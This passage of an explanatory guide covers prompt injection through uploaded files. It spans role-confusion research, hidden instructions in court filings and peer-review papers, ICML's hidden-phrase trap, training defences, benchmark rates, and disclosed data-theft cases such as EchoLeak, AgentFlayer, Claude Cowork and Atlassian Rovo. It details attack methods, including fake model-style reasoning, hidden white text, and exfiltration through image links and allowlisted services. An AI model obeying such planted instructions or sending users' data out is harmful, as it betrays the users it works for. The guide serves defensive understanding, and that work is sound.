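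### How the model tells who is speaking

Special tokens in the model's input give each stretch of text a role, such as system prompt, user message, tool result or the model's own earlier reasoning. The roles are meant to carry different amounts of authority. The model should follow the user's requests but treat a tool result only as information. Some software puts an uploaded file's text inside the user's message, so the role tokens don't separate it from what the user wrote.

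Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tokens to work out where text comes from. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tokens for five roles in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Every role had the same passages, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tokens.

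In real conversations, the classifier also responded to writing style. When the researchers labelled user-written messages as tool results, it gave them an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and at most 20% of being tool output. These results suggest that the tokens labelling a text don't alone determine how a model represents it.

The next experiment linked this confusion to obedience. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a webpage containing a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated it least like user text and 70% of the time when the classifier rated it most like user text.

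The researchers also wrote fake reasoning in the style a model uses for its own. In a test with agents, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding fake reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, fake reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when another model reworded the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, which is good evidence that style itself affects obedience.

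Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. If so, a model would reject a suspicious command but follow an unfamiliar or innocent-looking one. But the classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, and the researchers could apply it only to four open models of moderate size. The largest commercial models may separate roles better.

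### Instructions the user wants followed

Ignoring every instruction in a file would protect an assistant from injections, but it would also make the assistant useless for much office work. Suppose the supplier sends the employee a registration form that asks for dates in a certain format and tells companies outside the EU to skip section 4. If she asks the assistant to fill it in, she wants it to follow both instructions. The same is true of a template that says where to put the summary, or an assignment that tells students to show their working.

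The user's request authorises some of the file's instructions, but rarely specifies which. If an employee asks the assistant to fill in a supplier's form, she probably means the fields she can see that belong to the task. But a hidden field for her department's maximum budget looks like any other field to the model. Filling it in would give the supplier an advantage in the negotiation, even though the form contains no command addressed to an AI.

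Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested a harmless version of this situation with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. A second version of the PDF looked the same, but its extractable text also included a sixth problem, a question asking the AI to identify itself, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

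Both assistants solved only the visible problems in the ordinary quiz. In the altered quiz, neither identified itself in the answer sheet or complied with the signing request, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude explained that the problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Before solving it, Codex wrote that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions".

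Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the test can't show how often this happens. But the results are consistent with models recognising familiar attacks. Another equation belongs in an algebra quiz, where a request for a signature is suspicious.

It is debatable whether solving the problem was a mistake. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and both assistants disclosed that the problem was hidden, so the user could delete the answer. But with the budget field, disclosure would help only if the employee read it before returning the form, so the assistant should ask her first.

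### Hidden instructions in court

In July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in tiny white text in two filings. The instructions told any AI that read the filings to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. The judge noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha.

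The plaintiff's instructions had no effect on any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Berman reports in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) that the judge considered the attempt itself wrong and compared it to a secret communication with the court that the other side cannot see or answer. Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to check what an AI tool produces, but it did not cover tampering with what another person's tool reads. The judge therefore relied on the court's general authority and the duty to be honest with it.

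The plaintiff said he was auditing the court to find out whether an AI was reading his filings. The judge did not believe him, partly because he hid more messages after a written warning. The court let the case continue but required him to file everything on paper from then on, which is fairly effective because white text doesn't show up in print. However, the plaintiff told 404 Media that very light grey text might still survive printing and scanning (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 2026).

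404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. The ruling is better evidence of this than the reply, since a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning after the fact. But the ruling is only one trial, and the motion may have been weak enough to lose even if the instructions had influenced the model.

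A Brazilian labour court had dealt with a similar case a few months earlier. The court found white text on a white background in a statement of claim, and the judge imposed a penalty of 10% of the claim's value, according to *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados. The firm describes the text as an instruction to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, which would affect the opposing side's lawyers. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) instead says the target was Galileu, an AI system that the court uses. Neither account reports that the text changed a decision.

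### What hidden prompts do to peer reviews

Researchers have studied this question more closely in scientific peer review. Some reviewers give a submitted paper to an AI assistant and ask it to write the review, so an author has a reason to put instructions for it in the paper. In June 2025, people found that several papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions to give a positive review.

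*Publish to Perish* (Collu and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these prompts on GPT-4o, five times each, and found no clear benefit. The model listed weaknesses even though the prompt told it not to, and it rated the papers highly both with and without the prompt. The researchers then designed their own prompts and tested them on 26 rejected papers and four commercial models. According to a summary in *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), these carefully written prompts reliably changed a review's tone, inserted chosen markers or prevented a useful review.

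Larger experiments have also produced mixed results. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used a range of models to generate 1,000 reviews of papers from the 2024 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Very simple hidden prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without the prompts, which could therefore raise their rates by less than five percentage points.

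*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured ratings instead of acceptance. Across 1,441 papers, a planted request for a positive review raised the average rating from about 6.86 to 7.21. Repeating the request had little further effect. The strengths and weaknesses that the model discussed hardly changed, so a reader who looked only at the comments would find it hard to detect the tampering.

Attackers can raise review scores much further by refining the prompt. Gharami and colleagues summarise a study by Zhou and colleagues, who tested 100 ICLR submissions on three AI reviewers. A fixed prompt raised scores significantly. When the researchers revised the prompt using feedback from a substitute reviewer, scores rose close to the maximum within a few rounds. A simple detector reduced the success rate, but prompts adapted to it still got past.

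An author needs only a similar model to do this, not access to the real reviewer's account. The finding therefore matters more than the failure of the prompts in real papers, whose authors may never have tested them.

The reviewer's request also matters. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports an informal test in which the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. If this holds more widely, the employee would be safer asking for the three worst terms in the quotation than asking whether it is a good offer.

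How a file is ingested can also determine whether an injection reaches the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid text at the end of rejected papers to test AI review systems. One system usually cut off a paper's conclusion to save space, so it would often have missed the text by accident. The researchers had to add the text directly to that system's input to test the model.

There is much less evidence about résumés. The legal blog Alston Privacy warns that employers increasingly use AI to screen material from other people, but neither it nor Li reports a case in which hidden text got someone an interview. The peer-review experiments are the closest substitute, because an author and an applicant both want a high score from a reader who may not look closely. An increase of 0.35 points would not help most applicants, but it could change the result for someone just below a cut-off.

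### Hidden text as a trap for undisclosed AI use

Conferences can use the same weakness to find reviewers who use AI without permission. ICML, a large machine learning conference, did this in 2026. One of its two reviewing policies banned language models, and the other allowed them for limited purposes. Reviewers chose which policies they could accept, and the conference did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy.

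*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trap worked. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was reporting the hidden text.

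The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had broken that rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author assigned to review in return for each submission had broken the rule.

The trap mainly catches people who upload a PDF and paste the model's answer into the review form with few changes. A reviewer who edits the text, removes the instruction or uses a model that ignores it can avoid detection. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum and don't measure how many reviewers used AI.

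Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 0.01% probability that the method wrongly flagged even one review by someone under the ban. This makes it much fairer than a general detector of AI-written text, which judges writing style. The calculation covers coincidence, however, and there are other ways to harm an innocent person:

- The rejections also affected any co-authors of the 497 papers who had followed the rules, if they didn't know what their colleague had done.
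- A blind reviewer whose screen reader speaks the hidden instruction might take it for a real requirement and include the phrases.
- The organisers put the instruction in every submission. A reviewer who was allowed to use an assistant could receive a warning about hidden text and suspect the paper's authors of planting it.

The last two are possible but have not been reported. A conference could reduce the risks by telling reviewers beforehand that it may mark PDFs, and by letting a flagged reviewer respond before it rejects any papers. Advance notice would also help some violators avoid the trap, but ICML still caught hundreds of people even though its instructions became public early in the review period.

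Teachers can set similar traps in assignments, and Howard's sixth problem shows how one might work. A student who answers a problem that isn't visible on the page has probably given the file to an assistant. But both assistants in Howard's test pointed out that the problem was hidden, so the trap would mostly catch students who don't read what they submit. It could also catch a blind student who had no way of knowing that classmates saw only five problems. An answer to the hidden problem is a good reason to talk to a student, but it doesn't prove cheating.

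### Training models to resist injections

Developers try to keep the model from obeying text it shouldn't by training the model and by changing its input. One training method is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model learns to rank instructions by role, with the system prompt first, the user second and tool results last. When two instructions conflict, it should follow the higher-ranking one.

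A hierarchy doesn't settle cases where the instructions don't conflict. The supplier's hidden request for a recommendation doesn't contradict the employee's request for a summary, so the model can obey both without breaking the ranking. The same is true of the sixth algebra problem. The model also has to identify an instruction's role correctly before it can apply the hierarchy, and Ye and colleagues found problems with this step. They cite earlier research in which models learned to rely on an instruction's position instead of its role, because the two had always matched in training.

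An operator who can't retrain a model can mark the untrusted text. For example, the operator's software can insert a special character between the words of a file, and the operator can use the system prompt to tell the model never to follow instructions in text with that character. Because the mark runs through the whole passage, it is harder for an attacker to fake the end of the file and the start of a new user message. A plain warning in the system prompt is simpler but may be weaker. Ye and colleagues found that later text in a long system prompt registers less strongly as system text, so an operator should not put the warning at the end.

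StruQ, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines marking with training. It puts the request and the file in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the file. The developers then train the model on examples in which the file contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a successor from 2025, shows the model two answers to the same input and trains it to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the planted instruction.

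These methods train the model to distinguish more clearly between the request and the file, but a model that has learned to ignore every instruction in the file may also ignore the registration form's directions about dates. The employee could copy those directions into her request, but she would then lose much of the benefit of uploading the form.

Published results can also overstate how well such defences work. Gharami and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to 12 well-known defences. Most failed more than 90% of the time, even when their developers had reported failure rates near zero. The original tests used a fixed set of attacks, while Nasr and colleagues kept changing theirs until one worked.

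### Current success rates

The newest models do much better on standard tests than those from early 2026. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the instruction is in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

Anthropic uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that gives the attacker several attempts. The Decoder reports the results for Claude Opus 5 and three other models. VentureBeat reports results for the older Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in February while the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface.

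| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
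| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The companies used different attacks, so GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show which model is safer. The setting also matters, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a computer.

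The Opus 4.6 results also show why the number of attempts matters. A supplier who can send the employee only one quotation can still test 200 versions on a private account first and send the one that works. In that case, the success rate after many attempts is a better guide to the danger than the rate after one.

A good result on one benchmark can coincide with a worse one elsewhere. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, though Opus 5 has since beaten that score. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, concludes from the same system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. The analysis criticises Anthropic for reporting such declines under a reassuring headline.

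Attackers who adapt to the product still find weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Rehberger's attack never told the model to do anything harmful, which made it hard to detect by looking for harmful commands.

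*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. These are closer to an employee's work than a short test with one suspicious webpage.

Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something clearly harmful, so they give little indication of how often an assistant would praise a supplier or answer an extra question because of an instruction in a file. ICML's trial before its submission deadline is more relevant. Most of the leading models it tested inserted the two hidden phrases more than 80% of the time, probably because adding a phrase to a review looks like an ordinary part of writing one. Later models may do better, but a 2% success rate for data theft isn't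 evidence that a hidden request for a favourable summary would succeed as rarely.

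## What can a hostile file reach beyond the answer?

An attacker can use a hostile file to reach any data the assistant can read, and can steal it if the assistant can also send data out. Hidden instructions in the supplier's quotation can do little more than distort the summary if the assistant has only the quotation and the employee's request, but the same kind of instruction can lead to theft if the assistant can also search her mailbox and open web addresses.

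### Three conditions for theft

The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), identified three features that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If any of them is missing, this kind of theft doesn't work.

The quotation meets the second condition as soon as the employee uploads it. Suppose her assistant also has a connector to the company's cloud storage, where her department keeps competing quotations, and a tool that opens web pages. The supplier could use hidden text in the quotation to instruct the assistant to find the lowest competing price, add it to the end of an address on the supplier's website, and open that address. Web servers usually log requested addresses, so the supplier could read the price in its log, even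 if the assistant gave the employee an accurate summary.

Even without the connector, the supplier could learn something, because the conversation also contains private data. The employee may have typed the most she can pay, or uploaded a rival's offer to the same chat. If the assistant had no way to send data outside the chat, it might mention the rival's price in its answer, but only the employee would see it.

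The ways stolen data can leave are easy to overlook. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link can be enough, because the address can contain stolen text. An email tool can meet all three conditions alone: the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send messages from it. Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. Developers fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

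Models that are better at resisting injections lower the risk but don't remove it. Willison says a product that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security. The newest models do better than that on some tests, but an attacker can send one document to thousands of companies and needs only a few successes.

The three conditions describe data theft, but an assistant that can change things can also do damage without any way to send data out. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, an injection against a chatbot leaks a conversation, while the same injection against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could also run commands, send messages in the user's name and schedule itself to repeat. In the employee's case, an assistant with editing rights might raise a rival's price in her comparison table or copy the hidden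 instructions into other documents.

### Four disclosed cases

Security researchers disclosed all four of the following attacks in 2025 and 2026.

| Product | Published | Entry | Data reached | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak") | June 2025 | Email | Material in Copilot's context | Automatically loaded image | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT | August 2025 | Uploaded or shared document | Keys in Google Drive | Automatically loaded image | Soon after OpenAI learned of it |
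| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Word file | Files in a local folder | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Updates under way in January 2026 |
| Atlassian Rovo | August 2026 | Uploaded document | Jira tickets and Confluence pages | Web address opened by the assistant | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 |

The ChatGPT case is closest to the employee's situation. In *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs researchers connected ChatGPT to a Google Drive, hid tiny white text in a document and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. The text contained instructions to search the Drive for API keys, which work like passwords for software, and an innocent-sounding reason for needing them. ChatGPT then wrote an image link with the keys in its address. When the browser loaded the image to display the answer, it sent the keys to the server named in that address.

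OpenAI had anticipated this attack, so ChatGPT checked each image address before loading it and rejected the researchers' first server. The researchers got past the check by moving the image to Azure Blob, Microsoft's cloud storage, which the check allowed. Anyone can rent space there and log every request for an image, including the text in its address.

OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) dates the demonstration to 6 August 2025. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, OpenAI quickly fixed the specific flaw after an early warning. The method could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but a key is short enough to steal this way and may give access to much more.

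The EchoLeak attack reached Copilot through an email, because Copilot can add a stranger's message to the model's input when it retrieves material relevant to a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got through several defences. The email evaded Microsoft's injection detector and used an alternative way of writing links that the link-removing software missed. The browser then loaded an image automatically. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, but the permitted sources included a Teams service that passed the request on to the attacker.

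Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to do anything. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, describes an attack that could steal whole files. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a Word file presented as a guide that teaches Claude how to analyse them. Hidden text in the Word file makes Claude upload the largest document it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account, without asking the user for approval. That document is a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

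Claude ran the upload command in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could contact only a short list of internet domains. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic's API was on that list and that the hidden text supplied a key to the attacker's account. The list limited which companies could receive the file but could not stop it from going to another customer's account. Azure Blob and the Teams service had created similar gaps in the two earlier cases.

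PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, the stronger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious guide. Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying problem in the Claude chat product. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* repeats PromptArmor's allegation that Anthropic acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. After the Cowork report, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

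Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for products such as Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores a company's internal pages. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide with hidden text and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo does so, but the hidden text also makes it add data from tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and open that address, which sends the data to the attacker. Organisations can switch off Rovo's web search, but PromptArmor found that this left the page-opening tool available.

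PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and followed up twice. Atlassian gave the report a case number but sent no further reply, according to PromptArmor, and Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August. The Hacker News' *Atlassian Rovo Can Be Tricked* (2026) found no later update as of 8 August and notes that the finding about web search comes from PromptArmor alone. Another security company, Varonis, had extracted similar data through a specially prepared link to Rovo. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July, but neither company says whether the change affected the file attack.

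By April, a volunteer on Atlassian's user forum had told customers that a malicious file could not trick Rovo. The post, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* (Colon, 2026), argued that Rovo treats a file's contents as data rather than commands and can't bypass a user's permissions. The point about permissions may well be true, but it doesn't prevent data theft. In PromptArmor's attack, Rovo read only data the user was allowed to read, then sent it to someone without that permission.

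Reports on EchoLeak, ChatGPT and Rovo use "zero-click" for different situations. With EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. In the ChatGPT and Rovo demonstrations, the user uploaded a file and made an ordinary request, and "zero-click" meant that the theft needed no further approval. Users therefore had a chance to reject a suspicious file, which they don't have when a stranger emails them. According to The Decoder, a document that someone else shared to a user's Google Drive could also trigger the ChatGPT attack.

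### Has anyone used these attacks?

None of the four cases is a known theft by a criminal. The evidence against theft is strongest for EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access user data. Microsoft can check this better than outsiders can, but it is also judging its own product.

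Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports an attack on a real organisation through Rovo. The Hacker News cautions that this does not prove there were none. A victim might not notice an attack, because the Rovo chat later shows only the suggested ticket changes. The clearest record of the theft is in the attacker's server logs.

The OECD's AI-generated entry on the ChatGPT case describes the system as "exploited to cause harm", but Zenity Labs was demonstrating the attack with keys it had placed in the Drive for that purpose. An AI incident database that counts such demonstrations as harm will overstate how often thefts have occurred.

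People do put hidden instructions in real documents, as the court filings and scientific papers show. The people who did this wanted a favourable decision and had a legitimate reason to submit the files. A data thief also needs a victim whose assistant has access to something valuable and a way to send it out. Theft is therefore harder than influencing a review, but more companies will meet those conditions as they connect assistants to their mail and storage.

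### Attacks on the software that opens the file

The attacks above work only if the model follows planted instructions. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the extractor, and the model's resistance to injections doesn't protect against that.

PDF and Office files can contain fonts, images, compressed data and links between parts, and an extractor needs a lot of code to read them all. If that code mishandles an unexpected value, a crafted file may crash the program or, in the worst case, make it run the attacker's code. This puts the operator's server at risk, along with any other customers' files the server can reach.

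Another possible weakness is that XML documents can refer to content stored elsewhere. Suppose the XML in a Word file refers to a private file on the operator's server. A carelessly configured extractor might follow the reference and insert the private file into the extracted text. The attacker could upload the Word file herself, ask the assistant for a summary and read the stolen text in the answer. Extractors can prevent this by ignoring such references, which few legitimate documents need.

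A hostile file can use compression to fill the server's memory or disk. The ZIP method that Office files normally use can shrink highly repetitive data roughly a thousandfold, so a 50 MB upload could expand to about 50 GB. Besides checking the upload's size, the software has to count the data as it unpacks the file and stop at a limit, so it will occasionally reject a large but legitimate spreadsheet.

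Many AI products share the same few extractors, so a flaw in one extractor can affect many products until each operator installs the update.

Even a file with the wrong extension can make a conversation unusable. PromptArmor gave Claude a plain text file whose name ended in .pdf. After Claude tried to read it once, every later message in the conversation produced an error. PromptArmor suggests that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make Claude create and open such a file. The user would lose the conversation, which is far less serious than losing data.

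Operators can run the extractor in a sandbox with limits on time, memory and network access, so that a successful attack stays inside it. But sandboxes can fail. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used a Word document to break out of Microsoft Copilot's sandbox into its Azure cloud.

An attacker can still steal data from a working sandbox. In the Cowork case, the product had given Claude access to the user's folder, and the file left through a connection that Anthropic had allowed, without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine.

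### Limiting what the assistant can read

An attacker can't steal data that the assistant can't reach, so the employee could open a new chat, switch off the connectors and upload only the supplier's quotation. The assistant could then no longer compare the price with earlier quotations in the company's storage. If she uploads two of those herself, she exposes two documents instead of the whole archive, which may be a reasonable compromise.

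Anthropic advised Cowork users to avoid giving it access to sensitive local files, according to PromptArmor, but also encouraged them to use it to organise their desktops. Users might therefore have to find and move any sensitive files themselves before giving Cowork access to the desktop.

Companies can set limits for all their staff. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, but administrators can block it for particular apps. The Hacker News reports that blocking one Jira app leaves Rovo's search and chat available if another Jira app on the same site still allows them. An administrator who blocks a single app may therefore think Rovo has less access than it does.

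The other way to prevent theft on the input side is to keep out all untrusted content, but an assistant that can't read a supplier's documents is of little use to a purchasing department.

### Limiting what can leave

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the assistant's ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making an assistant much less useful. The employee rarely needs her assistant to load an image from an unknown server while it summarises a PDF.

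Such restrictions failed in the disclosed cases. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all limited the destinations, but each allowed a service an attacker could also use. Anthropic could have closed the gap in Cowork by accepting uploads from the virtual machine only to the user's own account. Atlassian's setting turned off search but not the tool that opened pages.

According to PromptArmor, the Rovo flaw exists because nothing stops the assistant from opening an address it has put together itself. A stricter tool would open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. This would block the supplier's simplest method, in which the assistant adds a competitor's price to an address. The user would lose some convenience, since an assistant sometimes has to construct an address to look something up. A small leak might remain if the assistant could choose among several addresses that the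 attacker had prepared, because its choice would reveal information.

Reddy and Gujral recommend combining several defences, including stricter rules about which sites a browser may contact, filters on the model's input and output, and access rules that depend on where text came from. EchoLeak got past several layers of defence in a row, which is a good reason to combine defences but also a warning that the combination can fail.

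### Asking the user first

An assistant can ask for permission before it sends data or contacts an unfamiliar site, but this protects the user only if the software waits for the answer. *Notion AI* (hapticpaper, January 2026) summarises a PromptArmor demonstration in which the software didn't wait. Hidden text in a résumé made Notion's assistant add an image to a page that tracked job applicants, and the image's address contained the page's text. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside address, but the browser had already requested the image, so the data left even if the user said no.

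A warning that appears in time can still fail if it doesn't show what data will be sent. The employee learns little from "Open this page?" if the competitor's price is at the end of a long address. A better request would name the recipient and display the data. But she would have to read it each time, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. Anthropic also advised Cowork users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agrees with Willison that it is unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers.

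Asking the user to confirm works best for rare actions with obvious consequences, such as sending an email to someone outside the company. It works poorly for loading images or opening web pages, which an assistant may do dozens of times in one task.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a single setting that closes many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the versions used in education and healthcare. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

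OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off deep research, agent mode and downloads of files for analysis. ChatGPT may also no longer display images in ordinary answers. Personal and small-business accounts also lose live access to outside services where that access conflicts with the setting's protections. These restrictions are fixed, so hidden text can't make the model lift them. Willison considers this a major strength, because other defences often rely on an AI system that an attacker may also be able to fool.

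Lockdown Mode should block both the image route that Zenity Labs used and a Rovo-style request to a live website. The employee could still upload the quotation, summarise it and run calculations on it. But she couldn't have ChatGPT check the supplier's current prices online or research the company in depth, and any search results might be out of date.

The protection is weaker in large organisations, where administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app make changes that an outsider might see. For example, an assistant that can comment on a document the department shares with the supplier could reveal a rival's price there. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but the app can still supply data that an attacker steals through another route. Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict network access in Codex.

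It also doesn't change file uploads or ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, so the supplier could make its offer look better than it is.

OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode. Willison points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined thief. A purchasing department that regularly opens strangers' files next to confidential bids has more reason than most to accept the restrictions. Users with personal or small-business accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, so the employee could look up live prices in one chat and keep the quotation in another.

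## Where does the user's data go after the upload?

An uploaded file goes to the provider's servers, which can store several copies of it. Deleting the chat removes only some of them. How long the provider keeps the others, and whether it can train models on them, depends on the product, the type of account and the user's settings. This applies to every upload, even when no malicious file steals data.

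### The copies one file can leave

When the employee attaches the quotation to a chat in ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the whole file. Its software extracts the text and may also build a search index or copy the file into a sandbox. The chat history holds her questions, the answers and passages from the file. ChatGPT also automatically saves many uploads to a collection called Library (Space on some plans) so she can reuse them in other chats. If she has memory switched on, OpenAI may use details about her from the file in later chats.

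In June 2026, OpenAI said that deleting a chat also deleted its files within 30 days. By November, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a copy saved in Library stayed there after the chat was deleted. A user who knows only the earlier rule may leave files behind without realising it.

| Copy in ChatGPT, November 2026 | Does deleting the chat remove it? | How long it lasts |
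|---|---|---|
| Chat, with passages from the file | Yes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| File saved in Library or Space | No | Until the user deletes it there |
| File added to a project | No | Until the user deletes the file or project |
| File given to a custom GPT as knowledge | No | Until the builder removes it or deletes the GPT |

Deleting only the saved file doesn't work either. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* explains that this removes the file from any projects that use it, but its content may remain in chats. The employee has to delete both the file and the chats, and the file may then stay in a Trash folder for up to 30 days. For connectors, OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT* warned in June that disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves its data in the chats that already used it.

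Less is known about the copies users never see. OpenAI's retention rules give no separate deadline for deleting extracted text or a search index. In Enterprise workspaces, some temporary files, which may include sandbox copies, can expire after 48 hours, and backups can hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

Memory rules also differ between products. Microsoft said in October 2026 that Copilot users delete saved memories separately from chats, and that switching memory off does not delete existing memories. In Gemini, deleting a chat stops the app from using it for personalisation.

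A temporary chat avoids several of these copies. ChatGPT doesn't save files uploaded in a temporary chat to Library, though OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### Personal accounts

Personal accounts differ mainly in how data is used for training and in what remains after deletion. The table draws on OpenAI's two guides, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's guidance for the Copilot app it released in August.

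| Product | Date of terms | Normal retention | Training on uploads | What can survive deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
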